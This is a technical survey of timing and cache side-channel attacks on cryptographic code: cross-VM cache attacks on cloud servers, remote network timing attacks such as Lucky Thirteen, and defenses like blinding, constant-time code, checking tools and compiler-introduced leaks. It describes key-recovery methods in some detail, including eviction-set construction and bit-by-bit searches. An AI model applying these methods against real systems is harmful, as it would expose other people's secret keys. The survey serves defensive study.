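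After six hours and 300 million measurements, 9,862 possible keys remained, few enough to try one by one. When the researchers limited each VM's share of processor time, data collection took 45 hours, but the attack still worked.

The conditions favored the attacker. Only two customer VMs shared the machine, and the victim decrypted continuously with the same key. Other tasks kept the remaining cores busy, so the attacker and victim ran on the same core more often. A provider can prevent the attack by giving each VM its own cores, as AWS now does for most of its VMs.

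### Flush+Reload

*FLUSH+RELOAD* (Yarom and Falkner, 2014) describes an attack that works across cores and needs far fewer measurements. It relies on page deduplication, a way of saving memory. Many VMs on a server may run the same operating system and programs, so a hypervisor can look for identical pages and keep one physical copy for all of them. A VM that tries to change a shared page gets a private copy, so tenants cannot alter each other's data, but they can still time their reads of the shared copy.

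The attacker loads a copy of the victim's program, waits for the hypervisor to merge the identical pages, and picks a line to watch, such as one in the square function. The attacker then repeatedly flushes the line from every cache on the chip, waits briefly, and times a read of the line. A fast read means that someone used the line during the wait, which brought it back into the cache. On one test computer, most reads from main memory took 270 to 290 cycles, and the researchers treated any read under 120 cycles as coming from the cache.

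Prime+Probe shows only that someone used one of the many addresses that map to a cache set. That computer had 8 GB of memory and a 6 MB last-level cache, so about 16,000 lines of memory mapped to each set. In Flush+Reload, the attacker and victim read the same physical line, so a hit identifies that line. The attack therefore needs shared pages. If each VM had its own copy of the program, the victim's reads would never bring the attacker's copy into the cache.

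The attacker can still get false readings, because processors guess which instructions will come next and may load a line that the program never uses. The attacker can also miss an access that happens during the timed read. A longer wait between flush and read makes misses less likely, but the attacker then knows less precisely when each access happened. Yarom and Falkner therefore chose lines inside loops, which the victim uses many times in quick succession.

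The attack was tested on GnuPG's RSA code with a 2,048-bit key. The attacking program monitored one cache line in each of the square, multiply and remainder functions, checking them every 2,500 cycles. By observing a single signature from another VM, it recovered 96.7% of the secret exponent's bits on average and at least 90% in the worst case. These figures come from a server running the KVM hypervisor, where the program missed an average of 66 of about 2,045 bits. On a desktop running VMware's hypervisor, it missed an average of 27.

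Even a few missing bits are a problem, because the attacker may not know how many bits a gap in the recording hides. A gap of about ten time slots could hide a single 1 or two 0s, and a wrong guess shifts the position of every later bit. However, errors rarely occur at the same place in two recordings. When the researchers merged random pairs of recordings from the server, at most one wrong bit remained. They concluded that recording two signatures is enough to recover the key.

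The test machines were otherwise idle, and the researchers expected other programs to add noise. They also made both VMs run on the same processor chip. If the victim ran several copies of GnuPG at once, the attacker could not tell them apart.

Yarom and Falkner recommended that public clouds turn off deduplication between VMs, which uses more memory but requires no new hardware. By 2015, virtualization vendors were advising customers against sharing memory between VMs, and Liu, Yarom and colleagues wrote in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks are Practical* that they knew of no provider that ignored this advice. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that other researchers had used Flush+Reload between customers of a commercial cloud by 2015. They also wrote that clouds still kept deduplication between tenants off. Programs under one operating system usually still share library code, so Flush+Reload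 remains possible between them.

### The last-level cache

Without shared pages or shared cores, an attacker has to use Prime+Probe on the last-level cache. Liu and colleagues identified several reasons why this is harder than attacking a level 1 cache. Most of the victim's reads hit in its core's private caches, so they never reach the last-level cache. The last-level cache is also far too large to fill and check all at once, and the attacker does not know which of its sets matter.

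The attacker could solve the first problem on Intel's chips at the time because the last-level cache was inclusive, which means it held a copy of everything in the private caches. When the attacker pushed a line out of it, the processor also deleted the private copies, and the victim had to fetch the line through the shared cache again.

To push out a line, the attacker needs an eviction set, a group of their own addresses that fill one cache set. These addresses are hard to find because programs use virtual addresses, while the last-level cache uses physical ones. With standard 4 kB pages, the two share only their lowest 12 bits. Six of these give the position within a line, so the attacker controls only six of the 11 bits that select a set. Intel also divides the cache into slices and assigns addresses to them using an unpublished formula.

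Liu and colleagues used 2 MB pages, which many hypervisors support because they speed up large programs. With pages of this size, the lowest 21 bits of the virtual and physical addresses match, and these include every bit that selects a set. They sorted addresses by slice through trial and error. They read one line, then a group of others, then timed a second read of the first line. A slow read meant that the group contained enough lines from the same set to evict the first line. They then repeated the test, leaving out one line of the group at a time. If the first line now stayed in the cache, the omitted line belonged to its set. The search took about 0.2 seconds for each set number and covered all slices.

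The attack found the relevant cache sets by monitoring them one at a time and looking for a rhythm that matched decryption. It extracted ElGamal keys from several versions of GnuPG across VMs and cores. The newest of these versions had replaced plain square-and-multiply with a method that handled several bits of the exponent at a time by looking up a precomputed power in a table. The attack worked out the key from which table entries the program read.

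Irazoqui, Eisenbarth and Sunar also attacked AES across cores through the last-level cache in *S$A* (2015). Like Liu and colleagues, they used large pages and no longer needed deduplication.

### Amazon EC2

Another team extracted a complete 2,048-bit RSA key on EC2 in 2015. The researchers controlled both VMs, and the victim VM ran a then-recent version of libgcrypt, the library that GnuPG uses. Libgcrypt, too, looked up precomputed powers in a table.

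The processor's cache had ten slices of 2,048 sets each, so a table entry could be in any of 20,480 places, and it moved from one decryption to the next. Its position within a 4 kB page stayed the same, however, which narrowed the possibilities to 320. The attacker watched one of these places and waited for the entry to land there by chance. To build eviction sets quickly, the team had first worked out Intel's formula for assigning addresses to slices, using an identical processor of its own.

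The team recorded 4,000 decryptions for each of 16 table entries, or 64,000 in total. Only 8 to 12 recordings per entry contained a usable signal, close to the 12.5 expected from a one-in-320 chance. To reduce noise, the researchers chose cache sets that other tenants rarely used, then aligned and averaged the recordings. They corrected the remaining errors using the known mathematical relation between an RSA private key and its public key.

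This attack would not work unchanged on newer clouds. Zhao and colleagues point out that it took a long time and relied on large pages and an inclusive cache. Intel's server chips have not had inclusive last-level caches since the Skylake-SP generation, and some cloud services do not let customers use large pages.

### Google Cloud Run

Zhao and colleagues faced all these restrictions on Google's Cloud Run, where the two workloads might share a machine for only a few minutes. Their attack used another structure in the chip, the snoop filter, which is a shared directory of the lines that are only in private caches. The filter is divided into sets, like a cache, and when a set fills up and the processor drops an entry, it also removes the corresponding line from the private cache. An attacker who fills a set can therefore force the victim to fetch its data again, as with an inclusive cache.

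Noise from other tenants was the largest obstacle. Background programs accessed each set of the last-level cache 0.29 times per millisecond on a quiet laboratory machine and 11.5 times per millisecond on Cloud Run. If another tenant's data evicts a line during a test, the attacker draws the wrong conclusion about which addresses map to the same set. The best existing method for building eviction sets succeeded 98.8% of the time in the laboratory but only 56% on Cloud Run. At that rate, covering all 57,344 sets of the chip would have taken about 14.6 hours.

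A faster test leaves less time for interference, so the researchers reduced the number of addresses to check. The address bits that select a level 2 set also help select the last-level set, so two addresses in different level 2 sets cannot share a last-level set. This lets the attacker discard about 15 of every 16 candidates. The attacker then uses a binary search to find the useful addresses among the rest. If the first 40 addresses in a list evict the target line but the first 20 do not, the attacker tries the first 30, and keeps halving the range until they find the single address whose addition causes the eviction. That address belongs to the eviction set. With both improvements, building eviction sets for the whole chip took 2.4 minutes on average. An attacker who knows the target line's position within its page needs only 896 eviction sets, which took about three seconds to build.

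Zhao and colleagues also sped up the monitoring by reading all the lines of an eviction set at nearly the same time instead of one after another. When a test program accessed a set every 2,000 cycles, this method detected 84% of its accesses, while two versions of an earlier method detected 15% and 6%.

The victim was a web service that signed messages with ECDSA, a digital signature method. The researchers chose an outdated version of OpenSSL with a known leak. Each ECDSA signature uses a new secret number called a nonce, and an attacker who learns enough bits of the nonces behind several signatures can calculate the private key. This version of OpenSSL processed a 571-bit nonce in a loop, one bit per round. It performed the same operations for a 0 as for a 1, so the total running time revealed nothing, but the instructions for the two cases were on different cache lines. The attacker monitored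 a cache line that the victim fetched once per round for a 1 and twice for a 0.

The attacker still had to find the right set among the 896. In one example, the recordings of the correct set and an unrelated set looked much alike, with 50 and 48 accesses in 100 microseconds. But the victim's accesses to the correct set tended to be multiples of 4,850 cycles apart, because one round of the loop took about 9,700 cycles and the extra access for a 0 came halfway through. On a 2 GHz processor, a spacing of 4,850 cycles corresponds to a frequency of about 0.41 MHz. Zhao and colleagues calculated how strong each frequency was in every recording, and only the correct set showed a peak at 0.41 MHz. The search succeeded 94% of the time, and successful searches took 6.1 seconds on average.

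The researchers ran the full attack on 52 pairs of workloads and detected a signal in 47. They recorded ten signatures from each of the 47 victims and extracted a median of 81% of the nonce bits (the mean was 68%). Of the extracted bits, 3% were wrong. The attack took 19 seconds on average, from building the eviction sets to recording the last signature. The researchers did not use the nonce bits to calculate a private key. They assumed that the attacker knew the victim's library and could make the service sign messages by sending it requests.

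### What the victims had in common

All these attacks recovered small secrets. The AES key was 128 bits long, and even the RSA key fits in a few hundred bytes. That made it practical to measure the same secret many times and then try the remaining possibilities. An attacker could also check whether a recovered key was right, because a wrong key fails to decrypt a message or does not match the public key.

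The victims also used their secrets repeatedly, often because the attacker could request each use. Flush+Reload came closest to working from a single use, but it needed a second signature to correct errors. In the Cloud Run attack, each signature used a new nonce but the same private key, so the attacker could combine partial information from several signatures.

Most importantly, the secret determined which memory addresses the victim's code used. It selected table entries in AES, functions in square-and-multiply, and a branch of the program in ECDSA. Without that dependence, these attacks fail even when the attacker and victim share a cache. OpenSSL's RSA code in 2014 used the same cache lines whatever the key bits were, and Yarom and Falkner judged it safe from their attack even though its running time still varied. Programmers can rewrite leaking code to do the same, and a provider can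 protect unmodified programs by dividing the cache between tenants.

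## Measuring a server's secrets over the network

An attacker does not always need to share a machine with the victim. If the total time of a computation depends on a secret, anyone who can send requests to the server and time its replies may be able to learn that secret. Each request gives the attacker one time measurement instead of a detailed record of cache use, and the network adds random delays. Researchers have still recovered encryption keys by sending many requests and combining the measurements.

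### Kocher's attack on a secret exponent

*Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) showed that the total time a calculation takes can reveal a whole key. The attack targets the operation described earlier, in which a program raises a known number to a secret exponent. Each multiplication takes slightly longer for some numbers than for others. An attacker who knows the first few bits of the exponent can repeat the calculation up to that point, guess the next bit, and work out how long the next step should take for each message.

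The attacker then subtracts the predicted times from the measured totals. If the guess is right, this removes one source of variation, and the remaining times are less spread out. If it is wrong, the subtracted numbers are unrelated to the measurements, and the spread grows. The attacker can also detect a mistake and go back, because after a wrong bit none of the later predictions match the measurements.

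Kocher tested this on a 120 MHz Pentium computer with a 256-bit exponent. With 250 timings, the right guess left less variation than a wrong one in 88.5% of comparisons, close to the 84% that theory predicted. He took the timings on the computer itself, accurate to about a microsecond, so they did not show whether the method would work over a network.

### An RSA key from a web server

*Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (Brumley and Boneh, 2003) describes an attack on OpenSSL over a network. An RSA key depends on two secret prime numbers, p and q, whose product is public, so anyone who finds q can compute the key. To save time, OpenSSL did its calculations separately for each prime. This defeated Kocher's original attack but made the running time depend on how the number being decrypted compared with q.

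One cause was a shortcut for finding remainders, which sometimes needs an extra subtraction. For an input g, the chance of one is

(g mod q) / 2R,

where R is a fixed power of two. The chance rises as g approaches q from below and drops sharply once g passes it. A second effect worked in the opposite direction, because OpenSSL multiplied numbers of equal length faster than numbers of unequal length. The two effects rarely canceled completely, so the attacker could ignore which input was slower and look only at the size of the difference.

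This lets the attacker search for q one bit at a time. Suppose q is 181, or 10110101 in binary, and the attacker knows that it begins with 101. The attacker times the decryption of 10100000 (160) and 10110000 (176). Both are below q, so they take similar times, and the attacker learns that the next bit is 1. The attacker then times 10110000 (176) and 10111000 (184). Because q lies between them, their times differ clearly, which shows that the following bit is 0.

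In the real attack, the difference was only about 0.05% of the decryption time. For each of the two guesses at a bit, Brumley and Boneh therefore timed 400 neighboring numbers seven times each, or 5,600 queries per bit. They needed only the first 256 bits of q, since a known algorithm can calculate the rest. Recovering a 1,024-bit key took 1,433,600 queries and about two hours. The attack worked against an Apache web server in another building, half a mile away and behind three routers. The server rejected every message as malformed, but only after decrypting it, so the attacker could detect differences in decryption time from how long each rejection took to arrive.

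When the researchers added six no-op instructions to their test program, the timing difference for one bit changed sign. A program that passes a timing test may therefore start to leak after an unrelated update, or on another processor.

### How many measurements an attacker needs

Suppose a server takes D longer to answer one request than another, and random delays give each response time a standard deviation of s. The average of n measurements has a standard deviation of s/√n, and the difference between two such averages has one of s√(2/n). The attacker concludes that the requests differ if the averages are more than D/2 apart in the expected direction. For a 5% chance of error each way, D/2 has to equal 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

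n = 2 × (2 × 1.645)² × (s/D)² ≈ 21.6 (s/D)²

measurements of each request. If D is 1 microsecond and s is 1 millisecond, s/D is 1,000 and n is about 21.6 million. At Brumley and Boneh's rate of roughly 200 queries per second, timing both requests that often would take two and a half days, and the attacker would have the answer to one yes-or-no question.

The number of measurements an attacker needs grows with the square of the ratio of the noise to the difference being measured. Halving the noise cuts that number to a quarter, and looking for a difference ten times smaller multiplies it by a hundred.

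An attacker can do better than the formula predicts by comparing low percentiles of response times instead of averages, which the formula assumes. Crosby, Riedi and Wallach (2007), in *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks*, collected hundreds of millions of response times from a server that waited for a requested time before replying. Most replies arrived promptly, but a few arrived very late and distorted the averages. The fast end of the distribution was much steadier, so the researchers compared percentiles such as the 5th, the time within which the fastest 5% of replies arrived. With 1,000 measurements, their simulated attacker could detect differences of 200 nanoseconds on a local network and 30 microseconds over the best internet connections. These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the percentiles that worked best on the data.

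Distance did not predict how noisy a connection was. In one dataset, the computer with the least noisy connection was on another continent. An attacker with access to many computers can therefore test them all and use the one with the least noise. Brumley and Boneh's attack had failed over the internet, but Crosby and colleagues estimated that four of their internet hosts could have carried it out with fewer than 10,000 measurements per bit.

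### Comparing the order of two replies

*Timeless Timing Attacks* (Van Goethem, Pöpper and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to avoid most network noise. The attacker puts two requests into one network packet, so they reach the server at the same moment. The server works on both at once and sends each reply when it is ready. The attacker looks only at which reply the server sent first. The reply packets carry sequence numbers, so delays on the way back do not hide the order.

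HTTP/2, a widely used version of the web's main protocol, allows this because it can carry several requests over one connection. The server decrypts the first request slightly earlier, so the researchers compensated by giving that request extra parameters to process. The table shows how many measurements they needed for 95% accuracy when sending requests from a university in Belgium. A dash means at least one server required more than 100,000.

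| Time difference | Order of replies (pairs of requests) | Ordinary timing within Europe (requests) | Ordinary timing, Europe to eastern US (requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ns | 39,342 | – | – |
| 1 µs | 466 | – | – |
| 10 µs | 11 | 23,220 | – |
| 20 µs | 6 | 2,926 | 16,820 |
| 50 µs | 6 | 333 | 4,492 |

In the first two rows, a difference ten times smaller took 84 times as many pairs, which roughly follows the square law. The ordinary measurements within Europe had a standard deviation of 1.03 milliseconds, so for a difference of 10 microseconds the formula would require about 458,000 requests in total, 20 times as many as the researchers used. They too compared percentiles, and they counted an attack as successful if any pair of percentiles worked.

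The method exposed a leak at HackerOne, a company that collects reports of software flaws for its clients. Searches of these confidential reports finished sooner if they found nothing. If a client's manager visited a malicious web page, an attacker could make the manager's browser send pairs of searches and learn from fewer than 20 pairs whether a given word appeared in the reports. HackerOne had received eight reports of this timing leak but rewarded only this one, because it was the first to demonstrate a feasible attack, and then fixed the search.

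Comparing replies shows which request took longer but not by how much, and it works only if the server processes both requests at the same time. The steps of a cryptographic handshake happen in sequence, so the attacker would need another way to make two handshakes arrive together. Vanderlinden, Van Goethem and Vanhoef point out that where the method does not apply, remote attacks are getting harder in some respects, because faster processors leave smaller timing differences to measure.

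### Blinding, random delays and rate limits

Kocher recommended blinding as the defense for RSA, as did Brumley and Boneh. Before decrypting a message g, the server picks a random number r and multiplies g by r^e, where e is the public exponent. It decrypts the product and divides the result by r, which gives the same answer as decrypting g directly. The attacker still chooses g but no longer knows which number the server decrypts, so the search for q fails. Blinding slows decryption by 2% to 10%. OpenSSL 0.9.7b turned it on by default, and Brumley and Boneh confirmed that it stopped their attack. Even with blinding, the average decryption time can still indicate how many of the private exponent's bits are 1.

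Blinding relies on the algebra of RSA and similar systems. Constant-time code is a more general remedy, which removes the timing difference. A server can also hold every reply until a fixed time has passed, but then every reply takes as long as the slowest one.

Adding random delays is easier but weaker. If the standard deviation is r milliseconds for the added delay and s for the network's, the attacker needs 1 + (r/s)² times as many measurements. When s is 1 millisecond, a delay chosen uniformly between 0 and 35 milliseconds means the attacker needs about 100 times as many measurements, and it adds 17.5 milliseconds to the average reply time. Enough measurements will still reveal D, because the delay does not change it. Kocher gave the example of a system that an attacker could break with 1,000 timings. Adding a delay with a standard deviation of one second would raise that to about ten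 million, which Kocher considered too few for a cryptographic system, and users would have to wait several seconds for each reply. A delay with a sharp lower limit may add less protection than the amount calculated from the formula, because the attacker can concentrate on the fastest replies.

Rate limits restrict n, the number of times an attacker can time each request. If n is 1,000 and s is 1 millisecond, averages will not reliably reveal a difference between two requests below about 0.15 milliseconds. At one query per second, Brumley and Boneh's attack would have taken almost 17 days instead of two hours, and a server that replaced its key every week would have been safe from it. But an attacker with 100 accounts, each with its own limit, would need only four hours. Rate limits therefore help when the leak is small, the secret changes and new accounts are hard to get. They would hardly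 have hindered the search attack on HackerOne, and they are a poor defense when a few requests are enough, as may be the case with language models' response times.

### Lucky Thirteen, a leak that survived its fix

TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, had a timing leak in an older mode called CBC. In this mode, the sender attaches a tag that exposes tampering, then adds padding to fill the last block. Early versions of OpenSSL skipped the tag check if the padding was malformed, so they returned an error sooner. An attacker on the network could alter an intercepted message, send it to the server and tell from the delay whether the altered message ended in valid padding. Changing one encrypted block alters the next decrypted block in a predictable way, so each altered message with valid padding revealed part of the original text. The official fix left a smaller timing leak.

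Versions 1.1 and 1.2 of the TLS standard instructed programmers to check the tag in every case and to treat a badly padded message as if it had no padding. The standard described the small timing difference that remained as "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable".

*Lucky Thirteen* (AlFardan and Paterson, 2013) exploited a timing difference in how TLS calculates a message's authentication tag. The calculation processes the message in 64-byte chunks, so its time rises in steps as the message gets longer. TLS also includes 13 bytes of header information in the calculation. With a common type of tag, these bytes meant that a message with at least two bytes of valid padding needed one step fewer than other messages. AlFardan and Paterson put the difference at a few hundred clock cycles, well under a microsecond on most processors.

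To recover the last two bytes of a block, the attacker may have to try all 65,536 possible alterations and time each one 128 times. Every error ends the connection, so this takes about 8.4 million connections, and the victim has to send the same secret, such as a password or login cookie, in each one. The researchers estimated that this would take 64 hours and did not run it in full. They ran an easier version, in which the attacker already knew one of the two bytes, and recovered the other every time with 65,536 connections. Malicious code in the victim's browser could reduce the number of connections to about 8,000 per byte of a cookie.

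All these tests ran on one local network. AlFardan and Paterson expected the TLS attack to fail or become much harder from more than a couple of network hops away, but they named cloud computing as a setting where an attacker could get close enough. DTLS, a variant of TLS for uses such as voice calls, was easier to attack because errors did not end the connection and the attacker could send several altered packets in a row to increase the delay.

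OpenSSL and other libraries released fixes in February 2013. Two years later, Amazon published its own TLS library, s2n. According to AWS, s2n defended against the attack by reducing the timing difference and adding a random delay of up to 10 seconds after any error. Albrecht and Paterson showed in *Lucky Microseconds* that the first release was still vulnerable, although it had gone through three outside security evaluations. Birr-Pixton (2015, *Lucky 13 in Amazon S2N*) had independently told Amazon that s2n's extra calculations did not guarantee the same number of steps for every message.

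Albrecht and Paterson also found that the random delays were too coarse to have much effect. Coarse delays can fail however long they are. If every delay is a whole number of milliseconds, for example, an attacker can still distinguish a calculation that takes 0.2 milliseconds from one that takes 0.7 by looking only at the fractional part of the total time.

Amazon later adopted a finer and longer delay. *A closer look at ROBOT, BB Attacks, timing attacks in general*, a message to the TLS standards group's mailing list, describes a random wait of 10 to 30 seconds after an error, chosen with nanosecond precision. If the delay is evenly distributed, its standard deviation is about 5.8 seconds, and an attacker comparing averages would need some 7 trillion measurements of each case to detect a difference of 10 microseconds. The attacker can run many measurements in parallel, but would still have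 to cause trillions of failed connections. Such long delays are tolerable because honest users rarely trigger these errors, but a service whose normal replies leak information could not make every customer wait 20 seconds.

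## Writing code whose timing does not depend on secrets

Cryptographic programmers usually try to remove timing leaks rather than hide them behind delays. They write constant-time code, which performs the same steps and accesses the same memory addresses whatever the secret is.

Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2025), in *Let's DOIT*, give three rules that constant-time code typically follows:

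- Never branch on a condition that depends on a secret.
- Never read or write memory at an address that depends on a secret.
- Never use a secret as input to an arithmetic instruction whose duration depends on its inputs.

Square-and-multiply breaks the rule against branching on secrets, and table-based AES breaks the rule against memory addresses that depend on secrets. The name "constant-time" is slightly misleading, because the running time may depend on anything that is not secret. For example, encrypting a longer message takes longer, which the rules allow because cryptographers normally treat message length as public.

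### Replacing a branch and a table lookup

Suppose a program must set r to a if a secret bit is 1 and to b if it is 0. An ordinary "if" would run different instructions in the two cases. The constant-time version first computes a mask m, whose bits are all 1 if the secret bit is 1 and all 0 otherwise. Subtracting the secret bit from zero does this, because computers represent −1 as a row of 1s. The program then calculates

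r = (a AND m) OR (b AND NOT m).

With a = 1100 and b = 1010, the steps are:

| Secret bit | m | a AND m | b AND NOT m | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1111 | 1100 | 0000 | 1100 |
| 0 | 0000 | 0000 | 1010 | 1010 |

The processor runs the same instructions and reads both a and b in either case. A programmer can repair square-and-multiply this way by multiplying after every square and using the mask to keep or discard the product. Since about half the bits of a random exponent are 1, the original method needs about 1.5 operations per bit and the repaired one needs two, which is a third more.

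A table lookup takes more work. To fetch entry s of a 256-entry table, the program reads all 256 entries, masks out all but entry s, and combines the results with OR. It also has to compute each mask without a branch. For entry i, it calculates x = i XOR s, which is zero only if i equals s, so x − 1 is negative only when i = s. Negative numbers start with a 1 bit, so copying the first bit of x − 1 into every position gives the mask.

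AES makes 160 lookups to encrypt 16 bytes, so this method would need 40,960 reads. Reading one entry from each of the table's 16 cache lines would be faster, but the address within each line would still depend on the secret. Programmers have therefore looked for ways to avoid the table, such as bitslicing, which calculates the table's output from logical operations such as AND and XOR, usually for several blocks of data at once.

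### How the practice spread

Kocher's 1996 paper named branches, cache hits, multiplication and division as sources of timing differences. Yet when NIST chose the AES cipher in 2000, it described table lookups in its evaluation as not vulnerable to timing attacks. Bernstein (2004), in *Cache-timing attacks on AES*, showed that table lookups were vulnerable and warned against using them in ciphers at all. By 2005 Bernstein had recovered an AES key from a test server. Finney (2005), in *AES cache timing attack*, called that server "somewhat artificial" because it reported its own encryption time, but expected the attack to work on ordinary servers with more requests.

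NaCl, a cryptographic library that Bernstein helped write, was among the projects that made it normal to avoid secret-dependent branches and memory addresses throughout the code. Hardware solved much of the AES problem. In 2010 Intel began selling processors with instructions that carry out a round of AES inside the core, without reading a table from memory. Newer ciphers such as ChaCha20 need no tables. When researchers compared eight leading libraries in 2023, all eight libraries' developers claimed that their ChaCha20 code was constant-time, but OpenSSL's and Mbed TLS's developers did not claim this for the AES code in the comparison.

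Programmers can easily break a rule by accident, so researchers have built tools to check for violations. Adam Langley's ctgrind (2010) adapted Valgrind, a program that looks for memory errors. Valgrind can warn when a program branches on an uninitialized value or uses one as an address. Langley's version marks secrets as uninitialized, so the same warnings point to timing leaks. Trusted Firmware's *Tools for testing constant-flow code* lists ctgrind as obsolete, but a later tool, timecop, uses the same method with current versions of Valgrind.

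*A Systematic Evaluation of Automated Tools for Side-Channel Vulnerabilities Detection* (Geimer, Vergnolle et al., 2023) classified 34 such tools. The table compares four well-known ones, with their guarantees as described in *These results must be false* (Fourné, De Almeida Braga et al.).

| Tool | Year | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ctgrind | 2010 | Tracks marked secrets while the program runs | Checks only the code that the test run uses |
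| ct-verif | 2016 | Proves that the compiler's intermediate code follows the rules | Misses leaks that the compiler adds later |
| dudect | 2017 | Times a function on two classes of input and compares the results statistically | Offers no guarantee and does not locate the leak |
| Binsec/Rel | 2020 | Analyzes machine code using symbols in place of actual values | Covers loops only up to a set number of rounds |

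Geimer and colleagues tested five tools on 25 cryptographic operations and on four leaks that people had found by hand. Public-key operations were too demanding for most tools. Some tools missed leaks because they did not support instructions that process several numbers at once, or because the program generated its secret internally instead of receiving it as input.

Some libraries come with a mathematical proof that their code is correct and follows the rules. To get this proof, developers must rewrite all the code in a special language. In one such language, Jasmin, the programmer labels each function input as public or secret. A checker then either accepts the program or reports where it leaks.

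### Why developers skip the tools

Jancar, Fourné and colleagues (2022) surveyed 44 developers of 27 prominent open-source cryptographic libraries for *They're not that hard to mitigate*. The developers knew about timing attacks and how damaging they can be, but often put other work first because they expected constant-time code to take a lot of time and effort. Many were willing to treat side channels as a threat, yet very few used tools to look for them. The tools were not ready to use, so running one took time and expertise. An older post on Jancar's blog, neuromancer.sk, counted only four open-source libraries that ran such checks automatically, like ordinary tests.

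Fourné and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the survey, then studied how 24 computer science students used the tools. Each student had up to 16 hours to check and repair ten small programs and examine parts of two real libraries. All six tools had usability problems serious enough to hinder the students. Professional developers might have coped better, but the researchers had already done one of the hardest steps by installing the tools. Installing ct-verif, for example, meant finding undocumented versions of other software and patching them by hand.

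### Compilers that put the branch back

Programmers mostly write constant-time code in languages such as C, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions. The compiler must preserve the program's results but can change how the program computes them. If it detects that a masked selection does the same thing as an "if", it may produce a branch.

Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, measured how often compilers introduce secret-dependent behavior. They compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six processor families with many versions of GCC and LLVM. They ran each program with different keys and compared which instructions and addresses it used. Of the 5,716 compiled binaries, 7.5% had at least one secret-dependent branch or other control-flow change that the compiler had introduced, and 6.4% had at least one secret-dependent memory access. These leaks affected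 five of the eight libraries.

One of the five was HACL*, whose source code had been formally verified to be free of such leaks. It used the same masked selection as the example above. LLVM recognized the pattern and replaced it with an internal "select" instruction, which a later stage of the compiler translates differently for each processor. On RISC-V and 32-bit Intel processors, several LLVM versions turned the select instruction into branches. On some Arm processors, LLVM used the secret to calculate the address of the chosen value and then read only that value.

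The Botan library multiplied a constant by a secret bit and XORed the result into a number. When LLVM compiled this for RISC-V, the resulting code skipped the XOR if the bit was 0, since XORing with 0 changes nothing. Leaks were less common on the most widely used processors, but LLVM also introduced one into code that selects a value in the BearSSL library on 64-bit Intel and Arm chips.

Schneider and colleagues did not try to steal keys, and some of the leaks may reveal too little to be useful to an attacker. Their method also missed some leaks. For example, they kept all random numbers fixed, so they could not detect code that leaks a signature's nonce.

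Newer compilers generally introduced more leaks than older ones, probably because they optimize more aggressively. In a student thesis, *The disappearance of constant time execution*, Dankbaar also found more violations with newer compiler versions. Turning optimization off reduced the number of leaks in Schneider and colleagues' tests but did not eliminate them. Small changes to the source code also affected whether leaks appeared. Every compiler they tried kept one library's masked selection intact until they moved it into a separate function.

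Cryptographers get around this problem by writing assembly code, disguising their masks from the compiler or disabling optimization, according to *Constant-Time Coding Support in LLVM* (2025), a presentation by the security company Trail of Bits. The company has proposed a more direct solution, a selection command that LLVM must translate without a branch. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) described the change as under review in December 2025. Alexandre posted another revision of the patch in May 2026, in *Native ct.select support for ARM64* (2026).

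### KyberSlash and the cost of a division

New cryptographic standards create new opportunities for mistakes. Kyber, which NIST has standardized as ML-KEM, is a method for agreeing on a secret key that should withstand quantum computers. Its official reference code avoided secret-dependent branches and addresses, but it divided secret numbers by 3,329. In *KyberSlash*, Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025) used the timing of those divisions to recover secret keys.

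One of the divisions turns a number x between 0 and 3,328 into a bit of the decrypted message. The bit should be 0 if x is near either end of the range and 1 if it is near the middle. The code calculates

(2x + 1,664) / 3,329,

rounds down, and keeps the last bit of the answer. If x is 100, the quotient rounds down to 0 and the bit is 0. If x is 1,700, the quotient rounds down to 1 and the bit is 1. If x is 3,300, it rounds down to 2, which is 10 in binary, so the bit is 0 again.

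A processor's division instruction takes longer for some inputs than for others. When the divisor is fixed, compilers usually replace the division with a faster multiplication. Here, multiplying by 80,636 and dropping the last 28 bits gives the same answer. A programmer who inspected the compiled code could easily conclude that it was safe. But GCC generally keeps the division when set to make the program as small as possible, a common setting for small devices.

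To exploit this, the attacker sends crafted ciphertexts that make the decrypted message depend on a small part of the secret key, so the decryption time reveals information about that part. On a Raspberry Pi 2, a program running alongside the victim recovered the key in all ten attempts, within two to four hours each. A related division leaked on a small Arm microcontroller, where the researchers again succeeded in all ten attempts, in under four minutes. They measured decryption times on the microcontroller itself, but the attack also worked when a separate device connected to it measured them.

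Maintainers quickly patched the affected libraries. Bernstein and colleagues also extended Valgrind to detect variable-time instructions that process secrets. They ran it on more than 1,000 cryptographic implementations and found the Kyber divisions and several other potential leaks.

NIST is also evaluating further post-quantum signature methods. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025) presents automated checks for them that combine timecop and a newer version of Binsec/Rel with two statistical timing tests. Checking the candidates before standardization makes speed comparisons fairer, since a leaky implementation may be faster only because it leaks. It can also identify methods that are inherently hard to implement in constant time.

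### When the processor breaks the rules

Code can follow all three rules, even after compilation, and still leak because of how the processor works. Modern processors adjust their clock frequency according to how much power they are using, which depends slightly on the data. *Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2022) showed that differences in power can therefore become differences in running time, even when a program takes the same number of clock cycles for every key, because the length of the cycles changes.

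Wang and colleagues used this effect to extract a full key over a network from constant-time code for SIKE, another post-quantum method. The changes Cloudflare and Microsoft made to stop the attack slowed their SIKE code by 5% and 11% respectively, according to Pwnie Awards' *The 2022 Pwnie Winner For Best Cryptographic Attack* (2022). Mathematicians broke SIKE itself later that year, but the frequency effect remains. The usual remedy is to randomize the secret data, as blinding does for RSA.

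Prefetchers can undermine constant-time code as well. A prefetcher loads data into the cache before the program accesses it, normally by extrapolating from the addresses the program has recently used. Some newer processors also have a data memory-dependent prefetcher, which examines the contents of memory. If a value looks like an address, the prefetcher loads the data stored at that address.

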